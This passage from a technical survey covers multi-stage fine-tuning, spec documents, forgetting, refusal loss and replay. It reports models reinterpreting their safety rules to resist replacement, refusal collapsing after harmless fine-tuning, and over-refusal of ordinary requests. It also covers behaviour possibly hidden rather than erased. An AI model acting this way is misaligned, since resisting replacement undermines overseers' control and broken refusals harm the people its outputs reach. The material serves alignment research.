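To test what the documents should contain, Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many narrower ones. The second and third were equally long, and they trained on the same number of tokens for each spec. chloeli's *qwen-3-14b-rules-spec-aft-cot*, which learned the bare rules from demonstrations alone, is again a rank-64 adapter.

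Both longer specs led to less misalignment than the bare rules. The two differed most clearly in policy misuse, the researchers' term for a model reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. For example, a model told to protect the company's interests might use that rule as a reason to stop the company from replacing it. With bare rules, the misuse rate was 20% on Qwen2.5 and 6% on Qwen3. Detailed subrules reduced it to 12% and 2%, and explanations to 2% and 0%.

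The result agrees with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that models learn more from examples of good conduct when the examples include good reasons. But each spec had its own demonstrations and documents, so part of the improvement may have come from better demonstrations. The comparison shows that explaining the rules is worthwhile, but not which of the two stages should include the explanations.

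### Stating a trait without acting on it

The Gemini 3 Flash study, Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, also compared the stages separately and together. It does not specify whether the researchers trained all the weights. The demonstration stage was more reliable, and using both stages often improved results further. General ability stayed about the same in side-by-side chat comparisons and on a coding test.

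The researchers also tested whether the models could state the traits. They asked open questions, such as what principles a language model should follow with people. Another model then scored each point in the answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched an intended trait. Training on documents raised this score much more than training on demonstrations alone.

Their early document-trained models did well on these questions but did not reliably show the traits in conversation. Behaviour improved only after the team changed how it wrote the documents and which checkpoint it started from. A developer who checked only what the model could recite would have thought the early versions worked.

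Documents, like demonstrations, can be consistent with more than one lesson. Google DeepMind suspects that if every document describes a situation where a trait is relevant and Gemini shows it, the model may learn to show the trait all the time.

### When a few demonstrations disagree

Baines and colleagues studied how much conflicting evidence it takes to undo the effects of a document stage. Although their final stage used LoRA, they trained every weight during the document stage and the chat training after it, so their main experiment is closer to a full-weight pipeline than Li and colleagues' is.

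One experiment used an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk might follow a charter, which doesn't mention cost and selects among qualified crews mainly by who has had the fewest runs that year, or it might pick the cheapest crew. One copy of a model was trained on documents about clerks who follow the charter, another on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a third on unrelated text. All three were then trained on 8,192 assignments in which both rules lead to the same crew.

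The researchers tested the models on assignments where the rules disagreed. They also repeated the last stage with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by ones that clearly favoured one rule. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, chose the charter's crew:

| Documents | All examples fit both rules | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
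| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

The first column is the best evidence here that an earlier stage can determine which lesson a model learns from a later one. Training on identical examples produced a model that followed the charter or one that maximised profit, depending on what the model had read beforehand. The effect also appeared, though less strongly, in Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion parameters. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the documents had no effect at any amount the researchers tried.

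The second column shows how fragile the effect can be. The charter documents came to 190 million tokens over four passes, but 164 examples reversed the model's preference. Those examples also made the model sensitive to price. Without them, it kept choosing the charter's crew even as that crew became more expensive.

The 2% of examples that Baines and colleagues call a tiny fraction were the only evidence that could distinguish the rules, and all of it favored profit. In the formula above, if each such example is three times as likely under one lesson as under the other, seven of them multiply the odds by 3⁷, or about 2,200. A model that learns well from evidence should therefore shift toward the profit rule. The practical worry is that a developer may not know the data contains such examples.

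Another of their tests is harder to explain this way. They made 10% of the examples favour the charter and 10% favour profit. The two groups should have cancelled out, leaving the documents to determine the model's behaviour, but most of the documents' effect disappeared. The model may have learned a third rule that fitted the mixture better than either of the original two.

The documents had more lasting influence in the table's third column. After the same 2% of examples favouring the charter, the share of charter choices ranged from 38% to 92% depending on the documents. The claim in the paper's abstract that conflicting data "erases" the effects of document training is too strong for this case.

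They also added conflicting examples to Li and colleagues' safety experiment, again with adapters. When 2% of the demonstrations showed misaligned answers, misalignment on Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31% with the documents and from 44% to 65% without them. The documents still helped a great deal, but a small number of bad examples had a large effect even with them. With 20% bad examples, the model with documents was as misaligned as the control. Qwen3 reached that point only at 80%.

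The trading models also showed the pattern Google DeepMind had seen. The answers of the charter-trained model that switched to profit still showed knowledge of the charter's clauses and stated a preference for following rules over making money. It did about as well on these questions as the model that followed the charter.

### Rules that appear only in documents

Developers hope that a model will apply a whole spec after seeing demonstrations of only part of it. Baines and colleagues tested this with documents that covered all seven of the charter's deciding clauses and demonstrations that clearly followed the charter but involved only five of them.

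The models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without the charter documents. On the two clauses that were not demonstrated, the documents raised the rate of compliance from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. The Gemma gain may be partly chance, because in the earlier test, four Gemma controls that differed only in how much unrelated text they were trained on chose the charter's crew between 26% and 43% of the time.

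Some of the benefit also came from worked examples of particular assignments, which appeared in about half of the charter documents. When the researchers replaced these examples with general descriptions for the two undemonstrated clauses, the gain on those clauses shrank in both models. In a separate test on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, they removed the worked examples for every clause and went back to demonstrations that fitted both rules. The model chose the charter's crew 37% of the time, compared with 65% with worked examples and 22% with unrelated text.

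A second invented setting gave a worse result. The researchers trained models on documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language with eight unusual features, then on code that used four of them. As this last stage went on, models of every size became less likely to use the other four. The training code contained none of those four, so the models may have learned from their absence not to use them. Here too, the document stage changed every weight and the final stage trained an adapter.

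### Whether the order is necessary

Li and colleagues compared each stage alone with both in sequence. Their results show that training on documents before demonstrations helps, but not that the documents have to come first. Shuffling the two datasets together or putting the demonstrations first might work just as well.

When Li and colleagues posted their work on LessWrong, a reader suggested training a model on the spec documents first, before it has any idea of itself as an assistant. The model could then take the spec as a description of what it is, whereas a model that already saw itself as an assistant might treat the same documents as a role its developers wanted it to play.

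One of the researchers replied that they train the base model first by default, but started from chat models in the safety experiment to see whether the method could help models already in use. The large improvement on Qwen2.5 therefore came from a model that already had an identity as an assistant. That counts against the strong version of the reader's argument, although starting from a base model might have worked even better.

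Google DeepMind ran its document stage early for a more practical reason. The stage often caused severe losses of ability, and the team thinks starting from a pretrained checkpoint helped because the model had not yet learned chat skills that the documents could damage. Baines and colleagues also built a version in which the documents came after 90% of the chat training. The task demonstrations came last in both versions.

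De Guzman reordered ten stages on GPT-2 XL, which is a rare test of order within a long sequence, but he trained each order only once. Reversing Li and colleagues' two stages would be easier. However, a model that finished on documents might do badly on the test only because it had stopped answering as an assistant. The comparison would be fairer if both orders ended with the same short round of ordinary chat training.

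## Why later stages can weaken earlier behaviour

Nothing in a later stage's loss protects what the model learned before. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) measured how much earlier skills weakened across four customer-support tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B to name a customer's intent, then answer questions from help articles, then summarise dialogues, and finally write chatbot responses. One version of the training changed every weight, and the other used LoRA adapters.

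| Skill, in training order | Before fine-tuning | Full, this skill only | Full, after all four stages | LoRA, this skill only | LoRA, after all four stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent classification | 89.7 | 99.5 | 25.9 | 97.8 | 78.6 |
| Question answering | 49.0 | 39.6 | 21.0 | 45.8 | 30.9 |
| Dialogue summaries | 38.2 | 53.0 | 48.4 | 53.5 | 47.4 |
| Chatbot responses | 29.4 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 37.8 | 39.6 |

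The intent classification score is the percentage of outputs that exactly match the correct label. The other scores measure word overlap with a reference answer.

With full-weight training, the later stages reduced the intent classification score from 99.5 to 25.9. Qwen3-8B had scored 89.7 before any fine-tuning, so these stages damaged an ability the model already had, as well as erasing the first stage's gains. The adapter version scored much higher, at 78.6, though its advantage may depend on the learning rates, as in other comparisons of the two methods.

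Laskar and colleagues also reversed the training order. Intent classification, now last, scored 98.9 with full-weight training, while chatbot responses, now first, fell from 42.3 to 27.4. A skill's position in the sequence therefore strongly affected its score. The model can learn all four skills together. When they shuffled the datasets together and trained every weight in a single run, intent classification scored 97.7, and the average across the four tasks was within a point of the average for four separate specialist models.

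### What a later stage does to an earlier loss

Suppose an earlier stage with loss L₁ ended at checkpoint θ₁, and a later stage then changes the weights by Δ. For small changes, a Taylor expansion gives the effect on the earlier loss:

L₁(θ₁ + Δ) − L₁(θ₁) ≈ g₁ᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀH₁Δ

Here g₁ is the gradient of the earlier loss at θ₁ and H₁ is its Hessian.

The gradient term, g₁ᵀΔ, matters only if the earlier loss still had a nonzero gradient when its stage ended. The later stage begins with a step of −ηg₂, which makes this term −ηg₁ᵀg₂. The earlier loss therefore rises at first if the two gradients point in opposing directions, and keeps falling if they agree.

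The curvature term, ½ΔᵀH₁Δ, describes how steeply the loss rises around a minimum. At a true minimum the term can't be negative, so a move in any direction makes it either raise the loss or leave it unchanged.

*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) drops the gradient term by assuming that the earlier stage ran until its gradient vanished. A short stage may stop well before that. De Guzman's stages on GPT-2 XL lasted only about sixteen updates each, and he published no evidence that any of them had converged.

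For example, a model might have a single weight θ and an earlier-stage loss of (θ − 1)². If the earlier stage reaches θ = 1 and the later stage moves the weight by −0.1, the loss rises by 0.01, all from curvature. If the earlier stage stops at θ = 0.5, where the gradient is −1, the same move raises the loss by 0.11, with 0.1 from the gradient and 0.01 from curvature. A move of +0.1 from there would lower the loss by 0.09. Stopping the earlier stage before it converges therefore makes its loss more sensitive to later updates, which can raise or lower it.

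In a model with many weights, the effect of a later stage on the earlier loss depends on the direction in which the weights move as well as the distance. Suppose the earlier loss has a curvature of 100 along one direction and 1 along another. A move of 0.1 raises that loss by 0.5 along the first and 0.005 along the second. A small change to the weights can therefore do more damage than a large change in a different direction.

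In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) used the curvature term to explain why some tasks are more fragile than others. They trained the base model Llama 2 7B for 100 updates on a safety task and then on a capability task, or in the reverse order. They call this standard supervised fine-tuning but do not specify whether every weight changed.

Accuracy usually fell more on the safety tasks than on the capability tasks. On a test of social bias, it fell by 43 points after training on science questions and by 47 after training on common-sense questions. Accuracy at recognising toxic statements fell by 38 points after training on yes-or-no questions, to 53%, little better than guessing. When the safety task was trained second, accuracy on the capability task fell by no more than about a point in six of the nine pairings and by between 7 and 17 points in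 the other three.

The average also hid differences between groups. After each of the three capability tasks, the model lost the most accuracy on statements about Muslims.

Two of the three safety tasks had ended in unusually sharp minima. If ρ(H₁) is the largest curvature in any direction, then

½ΔᵀH₁Δ ≤ ½ρ(H₁)‖Δ‖²

so a sharper minimum allows more forgetting for the same distance travelled. Across the tasks, this curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting. Ung and colleagues had only six tasks, however, and estimated each curvature from 50 examples. The tasks also differed in format, which could affect forgetting by itself. The one safety task with free-form answers lost less than 5 points in every pairing.

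The expansion is reliable only close to the earlier checkpoint, so *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) limits it to a single update or a small net change. For a full stage, the expansion explains what makes forgetting likely, but it may not predict how much will occur.

### Distance from the base model

A developer who fine-tunes a model often has no list of everything it could do before, let alone the Hessian for each ability. The KL divergence is easier to measure, because it needs only the two models and some prompts. For distributions p and q over possible responses y, it is

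KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

The divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows most when q gives very little probability to responses that are common under p. Swapping p and q generally changes the result.

Take a question with three possible answers, of which B and C are acceptable. Two fine-tuned models both learn to give an acceptable answer 90% of the time:

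| Model | A (wrong) | B | C | KL(base‖tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| First tuned model | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Second tuned model | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.42 |

For the first tuned model, the sum is

0.5 log(0.5/0.1) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.72) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.18) ≈ 0.805 − 0.235 − 0.059 = 0.51

For the second it is 0.805 + 0.832 − 0.214 = 1.42. The models are equally accurate, but the first still produces B four times as often as C, as the base model did, while the second now produces C more often than B. SFT on a dataset in which the writer always chose C would push the model towards the second outcome. Reinforcement learning that rewards both answers equally would push it towards the first, because the model samples B more often and so B is reinforced more often.

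Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that this distance predicts forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They report full-rank changes to the weights, so the training did not use low-rank adapters. When both methods reached the same score on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost a good deal, especially after maths.

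To look for the cause in a simpler setting, they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on digits alone. In this second stage, the network could answer with any even digit for an even digit and any odd digit for an odd one. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

A quadratic curve in KL(base‖tuned), measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. The same kind of fit was weaker in the language models, where it accounted for 71% of the variation (R² = 0.71).

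The toy problem was simple enough for Shenfeld and colleagues to calculate which set of fully correct labels lay closest to the base model. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The next-token loss therefore does not necessarily cause more forgetting, and much depends on how far the target answers are from what the model would have produced. This is encouraging for pipelines without preference labels, but they could calculate the ideal labels only for the toy network, and it is far harder to optimise the answers in a language model's dataset this way.

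A further experiment suggests that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it uses on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model during training, and that examples of bad answers aren't needed. On the chemistry questions, one version of the training sampled the model's answers and reinforced the correct ones without penalising the wrong ones. It caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. A method that also learned from wrong answers, but took all its answers from elsewhere, caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

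Why should distance on the new task predict damage to old ones? For a small change in the weights,

KL(base‖tuned) ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ

where F, the Fisher matrix, measures how sensitive the model's outputs on the new task are to each direction in the weights. This has the same form as the curvature term. If the directions that matter for the new task also matter for old ones, the two quantities will rise together. Shenfeld and colleagues say that they still lack a mechanistic explanation, and one of their own results counts against relying on the local formula. When they weighted the toy network's weight changes by a Fisher matrix for the old task, which should approximate the curvature term, R² was only 0.58.

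### Other explanations for the same pattern

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. The paper does not specify whether all the weights changed. It attributes the difference more to how each method moves probability than to the distance from the base model.

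SFT minimises KL(target‖model), which heavily penalises a model for giving very low probability to any of the target responses, so the model spreads its probability to cover them all. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(model‖target), which lets the model concentrate its probability on good responses it already produces. On the usual view, this concentration should make a model lose old abilities faster.

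Chen and colleagues simulated both objectives, using bell curves to represent old knowledge and a new task. When the model was a single curve, the usual view was right. By the time the model covered 90% of the new task, it had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old knowledge under the reinforcement learning objective, compared with 0.64 under SFT. When the model had two curves, one already over the old knowledge, it lost 0.12 under SFT and almost nothing under reinforcement learning, which moved only the other curve. A pretrained language model can already respond in many distinct ways, so the second case is probably closer to practice, although this simulation can't establish that.

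The two explanations predict different results when a model trains on answers it wrote beforehand. Chen and colleagues sampled answers from the initial model, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on them. These models forgot considerably more than models trained by reinforcement learning to a similar score. Sampling new answers at the start of each epoch reduced the forgetting substantially. Shenfeld and colleagues' account might lead one to expect little forgetting even without the new samples, because they prove that, of all distributions that are always correct, this kind of filtering gives the one with the smallest KL(correct‖base).

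This favours the view that the data must be updated as the model changes, but it doesn't refute the distance account. A model trained heavily on a fixed sample can move far from the distribution the sample came from. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in these runs, although the model then learned less of the new task.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for a circuit, a set of attention heads that together produce its answers to science questions. After supervised fine-tuning on such questions, 52% of the base model's circuit was still in use, compared with 68% after reinforcement learning. The model trained with reinforcement learning also kept more of its earlier abilities, even though its outputs had a higher KL divergence from the base model's. The researchers do not specify whether they trained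 all the weights.

They conclude that KL divergence may be an unreliable guide to forgetting. But they measured it on the earlier tasks, while the law in *RL's Razor* is about KL measured on the new task, so the result does not test that law directly. They also started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so they were comparing SFT with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. If SFT had already dropped half of the circuit, reinforcement learning must have restored some of it rather than preserved it. Because they tested only one model on one task, their results show that KL can mislead, but not how often it does.

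A model may also forget because it has little spare capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained all the weights of small models on English and Spanish, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a penalty for changing their earlier outputs. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without losing English, but one of the same size pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish only by losing some English. Small models meant to be inexpensive to run are often pretrained for a very long time, so they may be poor candidates for a pipeline with many stages.

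In these experiments, larger models forgot less than smaller ones pretrained to the same loss. But Hou and colleagues describe an earlier study in which forgetting increased with size between 1 and 7 billion parameters, so a developer can't assume that a larger model will forget less.

### Losing refusal after harmless training

A model can stop refusing harmful requests after surprisingly little training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, using examples that contained no harmful requests or refusals. They used the original model and two versions with an extra SFT stage of refusals written by GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered unsafely, as judged by another language model.

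| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, full | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| With 256 added safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| With about 10,000 added safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |

Fine-tuning every weight on 100 harmless examples broke refusal in all three models after only 25 updates (five passes in batches of 20). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave similar results. Training on extra refusal examples had brought unsafe answers down to zero, but 256 examples gave no protection against the later fine-tuning, and even with 10,000 the model ended up answering most harmful requests. A perfect score at the end of a refusal stage is therefore weak evidence that the model will keep refusing after later stages.

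Adapters did much better after 100 examples. With 5,000, the adapter-trained versions of Llama also answered between 31% and 59% of the harmful requests.

Guo and colleagues found that refusal was more fragile than other abilities, but those abilities declined too. The original Llama model's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after full-weight training on 100 examples, and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Their learning rate for full-weight training was 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the peak for OLMo 2's SFT. A lower rate would probably do less damage to both refusal and knowledge.

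Other studies find the same loss in different settings. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) safety-trained base models, then fine-tuned them on maths, film-review sentiment or code. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B both became easier to attack, although the researchers do not say whether they trained every weight. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school maths problems substantially weakened refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful data did.

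One possible cause is that a few examples in a harmless dataset work against the safety training. In the expansion above, they would act through the gradient term. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. This reduced the damage, but most of it remained. The original Llama model answered 52.7% of harmful requests after training on these examples, compared with 76.2% after training on random ones.

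*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a reason. Even if the first updates avoid the directions that matter for safety, the curvature of the new loss can bend the path towards them. Suppose the weights start with no movement along such a direction but accelerate steadily, so that after training time t they have moved ½at². If the safety loss has curvature λ in that direction, it rises by

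½λ(½at²)² = ⅛λa²t⁴

The paper proves that, for models and tasks that meet three geometric conditions, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by sixteen. This law could describe only the start of a stage, because in Guo and colleagues' full-weight runs, nearly all the damage had happened within 25 updates, and thousands of further examples added little.

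### Erased or only hidden

Twenty-five updates are unlikely to delete everything a model has learned about harmful requests. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that a collapse this fast usually hides an ability without destroying it. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to zero. Training on ten refusals raised the rate to about 99%. They do not specify whether these two steps changed all the weights. Guo and colleagues likewise found that ten safety examples restored refusal after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 restored it after training on 5,000.

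Ten examples might teach refusal even to a model that had never learned it, so quick recovery is not strong evidence that the earlier training survived. The right comparison is a base model with no safety training, given the same ten examples. Guo and colleagues checked the recovered models for side effects with multiple-choice tests, which would not necessarily show whether the models had started to refuse ordinary requests.

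Guo and colleagues also reduced unsafe answers by forcing each response to start with words such as "I'm sorry". For one model, the rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. They take this as a sign that the model retained its knowledge of safety, but a model trained only on internet text would also tend to continue an apology with a refusal.

Researchers translated the activity at each layer of the network into the words it favoured at that point. After further training on harmless data, words of refusal still became more likely in the later layers, much as before, but words of compliance rose sooner and higher. This suggests that the further training strengthened a competing tendency to comply rather than removing the tendency to refuse.

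In a better test of hidden knowledge, Zheng and colleagues pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on another 20,000, and within 150 updates its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. This was evidently full-weight training, since they measured weight changes throughout the network, including the input embeddings.

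They then took checkpoints from this run, retrained each briefly on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. The retraining data didn't contain the facts about the second half, so a model that had lost those facts could not have relearned them this way. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the checkpoint at 150 updates and to 96% for the one at the end of the stage, so the model had kept almost all the facts but had stopped using them to answer.

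Some of the loss in customer-support pipelines may be of this kind. Intent classification required an exact label, so a model that still recognised the intent but had learned to answer in full sentences would score zero. Zheng and colleagues trained a model on eight tasks in sequence and saw accuracy on some of them drop to zero, then rebound during later training. Laskar and colleagues did not test whether a little retraining would bring the labels back.

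In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how this hiding can happen. They pretrained a model on facts about two groups of invented people, drawing each group's answers, such as home cities, from a separate list. Then they trained it on new people whose answers all came from the second group's list. The model's recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on only the new people, and then declined slowly.

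Let zₐ(t) be the scores that the model gives to the possible answers for an old fact a after training time t. Palit and colleagues split the change into two parts:

zₐ(t) = zₐ(0) + c(t) + vₐ(t)

The first part, c(t), is the same for all old facts of one type, and vₐ(t) is specific to each fact. Suppose the right answer for someone in the first group is Boston, with a score of 5, and the best city on the second list scores 3. If the new training adds 4 to every city on the second list, that city scores 7 and the model answers wrongly, but Boston still outscores every other city on its own list. Subtracting the shared shift of 4 from the second list's scores restores the right answer.

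Subtracting c(t) from the real model's scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. That decline came from the fact-specific changes, and no single correction reverses it.

Palit and colleagues found much the same in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. When they removed the strongest single direction from the change to each weight matrix in its transformer blocks, the model again recalled most of the lost facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Recall recovered without this intervention when the new data described invented people with random attributes, as the model learned each person separately, but it never recovered when the new data matched real products to their manufacturers. They think this is because a product's type helps predict its maker, so the shared shift stays useful and training does not reverse it. They tested only one pretrained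 model, and the two sets of facts also differed in other ways.

The same reasoning may explain why refusal doesn't return during harmless fine-tuning. Every response in a dataset like Alpaca complies with the request, so a general shift towards compliance lowers the loss throughout training. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that, with full-weight training, unsafe answers were about as common after 5,000 examples as after 100. However, Palit and colleagues studied only facts, so extending this reasoning to behaviour remains a guess.

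If later training can hide behaviour without erasing it, it can hide bad behaviour too. The later stages could have made de Guzman's models more polite while leaving the behaviour of the evil AI in the early stories largely intact, and a short round of further training might then bring it back. His tests on the finished models can't rule this out.

A developer can use Zheng and colleagues' method to test whether later stages erased what a model learned in an early document stage. Suppose the documents taught the model twenty provisions of a constitution, and after two more stages it can no longer state them. The developer could briefly retrain a copy on questions about ten of the provisions, then ask it about the other ten. If the copy answered correctly and a model never trained on the documents did not, the later stages had hidden the knowledge without erasing it.

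## Ways to preserve earlier behaviour

The most direct remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes data from earlier stages into a later one. If a share ρ of the examples comes from earlier data, the later stage minimises

L(θ) = (1 − ρ)L₂(θ) + ρL₁(θ)

where L₁ is the earlier loss and L₂ the new one. An update that raises the earlier loss now counts against the total.

In the one-weight model used before, L₁ is (θ − 1)² and L₂ is (θ + 1)². Training on the mixture converges to θ = 2ρ − 1, where the earlier loss is 4(1 − ρ)² and the new loss is 4ρ². Without replay, these losses are 4 and 0. With ρ = 0.1, they are 3.24 and 0.04, so the first tenth of replay lowers the earlier loss by 0.76 and raises the new loss by 0.04. Each further tenth lowers the earlier loss by less and raises the new loss by more.

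Real models may need very little replay. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) reports that including as little as 1% pretraining data in the finetuning mixture kept a model from forgetting its pretraining set. The abstract does not specify whether finetuning changed all the weights. Preserving a trait learned from a few hundred examples may require a larger share of replay data.

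Suppose the developer of the invented assistant wants to stop her refusal stage from spoiling ordinary help. She keeps the 1,000 refusals and adds helpful answers from the first stage. A share ρ requires 1,000 × ρ/(1 − ρ) old examples and 1/(1 − ρ) times as many updates. She trains one model for each share and gets these (invented) results:

| Replay share | Old examples added | Training time | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses ordinary requests |
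|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 99% | 60% |
| 5% | 53 | 1.05 | 99% | 22% |
| 10% | 111 | 1.11 | 98% | 9% |
| 25% | 333 | 1.33 | 98% | 4% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 2.00 | 96% | 3% |

If she can accept a needless refusal rate of up to 5%, she should choose 25%. Going to 50% would take 1.5 times as long and gain one point.

Replay sometimes helps with the new task too. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained all the weights of 150-million-parameter models on web text and then on a small set of maths, code or instruction data. Mixing web text into the second stage lowered the loss on the new material as much as having up to 1.87 times the new data would have. With Llama 3.1 8B, replay raised success at web navigation by 4.5%, though they do not specify whether those runs changed every weight.

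The developer in the example added old training examples to the new ones. If she can't train for longer, the old examples have to replace some of the new ones. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, 2026) tested this by using old examples for 59 of the 256 training examples while Qwen3-4B learned medical questions. The largest drop on any earlier task shrank from 1.56 points to 0.68, but the gain on medical questions also fell, from 1.17 points to 0.49.

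They also found that replaying several tasks works better than replaying one. They trained the same model to classify opinions in Chinese text and measured its accuracy on four tasks left out of replay. That accuracy fell by 4.3 points without replay and by 4.0 when they replayed one other task, but rose by about a point when they replayed four others. The gain on the new task was about 28 points each time. They trained every weight in their learning-rate tests and probably did so here.

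### Choosing a few safety examples

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested which safety examples help most when only a few are available. They sorted the examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it, then mixed them into 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and trained LoRA adapters on Llama 2 7B. In trials with fifty examples of a single type, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most.

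They then selected only such refusals, in equal numbers from each category of harm, and compared this with random selection. An automatic scorer rated the models' answers to harmful prompts from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm).

| Safety examples added | Random selection | Refusals, balanced by harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
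| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Choosing safety examples carefully helped most at around 150 examples and made little difference from 500 upwards. Even at 150, adding another hundred random examples reduced harm more than careful selection did. Careful selection is therefore mainly useful when good safety examples are scarce. The paper's abstract reports a 41% reduction in harm from 0.05% additional data, but the matching result used 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000.

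Too many safety examples made the models reject harmless requests. The baseline was also a model fine-tuned without safety examples, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model kept its earlier refusals or learned to refuse during fine-tuning.

### Replacing data that is no longer available

A developer who starts from another company's chat model rarely has its training data. In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) used the model to generate substitute data. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, which it continued with a plausible user request, and collected 100,000 requests this way. Llama, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct each wrote three answers to every request. All three models then scored the nine answers, and the researchers kept the best.

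They mixed this data with medical questions and answers, which made up 17% of the total, and trained all the weights. On four tests of general ability, the original model averaged 39.00 and the fine-tuned model 39.21. Replacing the generated data with each of eight public instruction datasets gave averages from 35.91 to 38.81. A simpler version of the generated data, with one unfiltered answer per request from Llama itself, also averaged 38.81. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the right requests, so a developer could skip the expensive committee.

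Ding and Wang do not compare the models' medical scores, so it is unclear whether replay impairs new learning. A replay share of 83% also means almost six times as many updates as training on the medical data alone. Ding and Wang give only one score per dataset, with no repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths may be due to chance.

Marek and colleagues doubted that chat models could reliably write user requests, because developers usually mask those tokens in training. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the token that marks the start of a text. It produced text resembling pretraining data, including the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. They then fine-tuned the model on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, with the loss

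L(θ) = L₂(θ) + λL_replay(θ)

Here λ plays the same role as ρ/(1 − ρ) in the mixture above. L_replay was the KL divergence between the old and new models' next-token predictions on the generated text. Using this loss almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

The KL version worked equally well on text from the training data of OLMo 3, a different model. Replaying the same text with the ordinary next-token loss caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because that loss trains the model to imitate an unfamiliar corpus, while the KL term only trains it to keep its earlier predictions. The KL version is therefore the better choice for a developer who has to guess what the earlier data was.

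The researchers also trained a model with only 2 million parameters on a sequence of tasks: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. Before each new task, they sampled examples of the old ones from a frozen copy of the model to use as replay, and the model forgot nothing. Without replay, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. Neither experiment tested refusal. Text sampled from a start token might contain few harmful requests, so a developer who wants to preserve refusals should probably generate replay from prompts the model should refuse.

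### Lowering the learning rate

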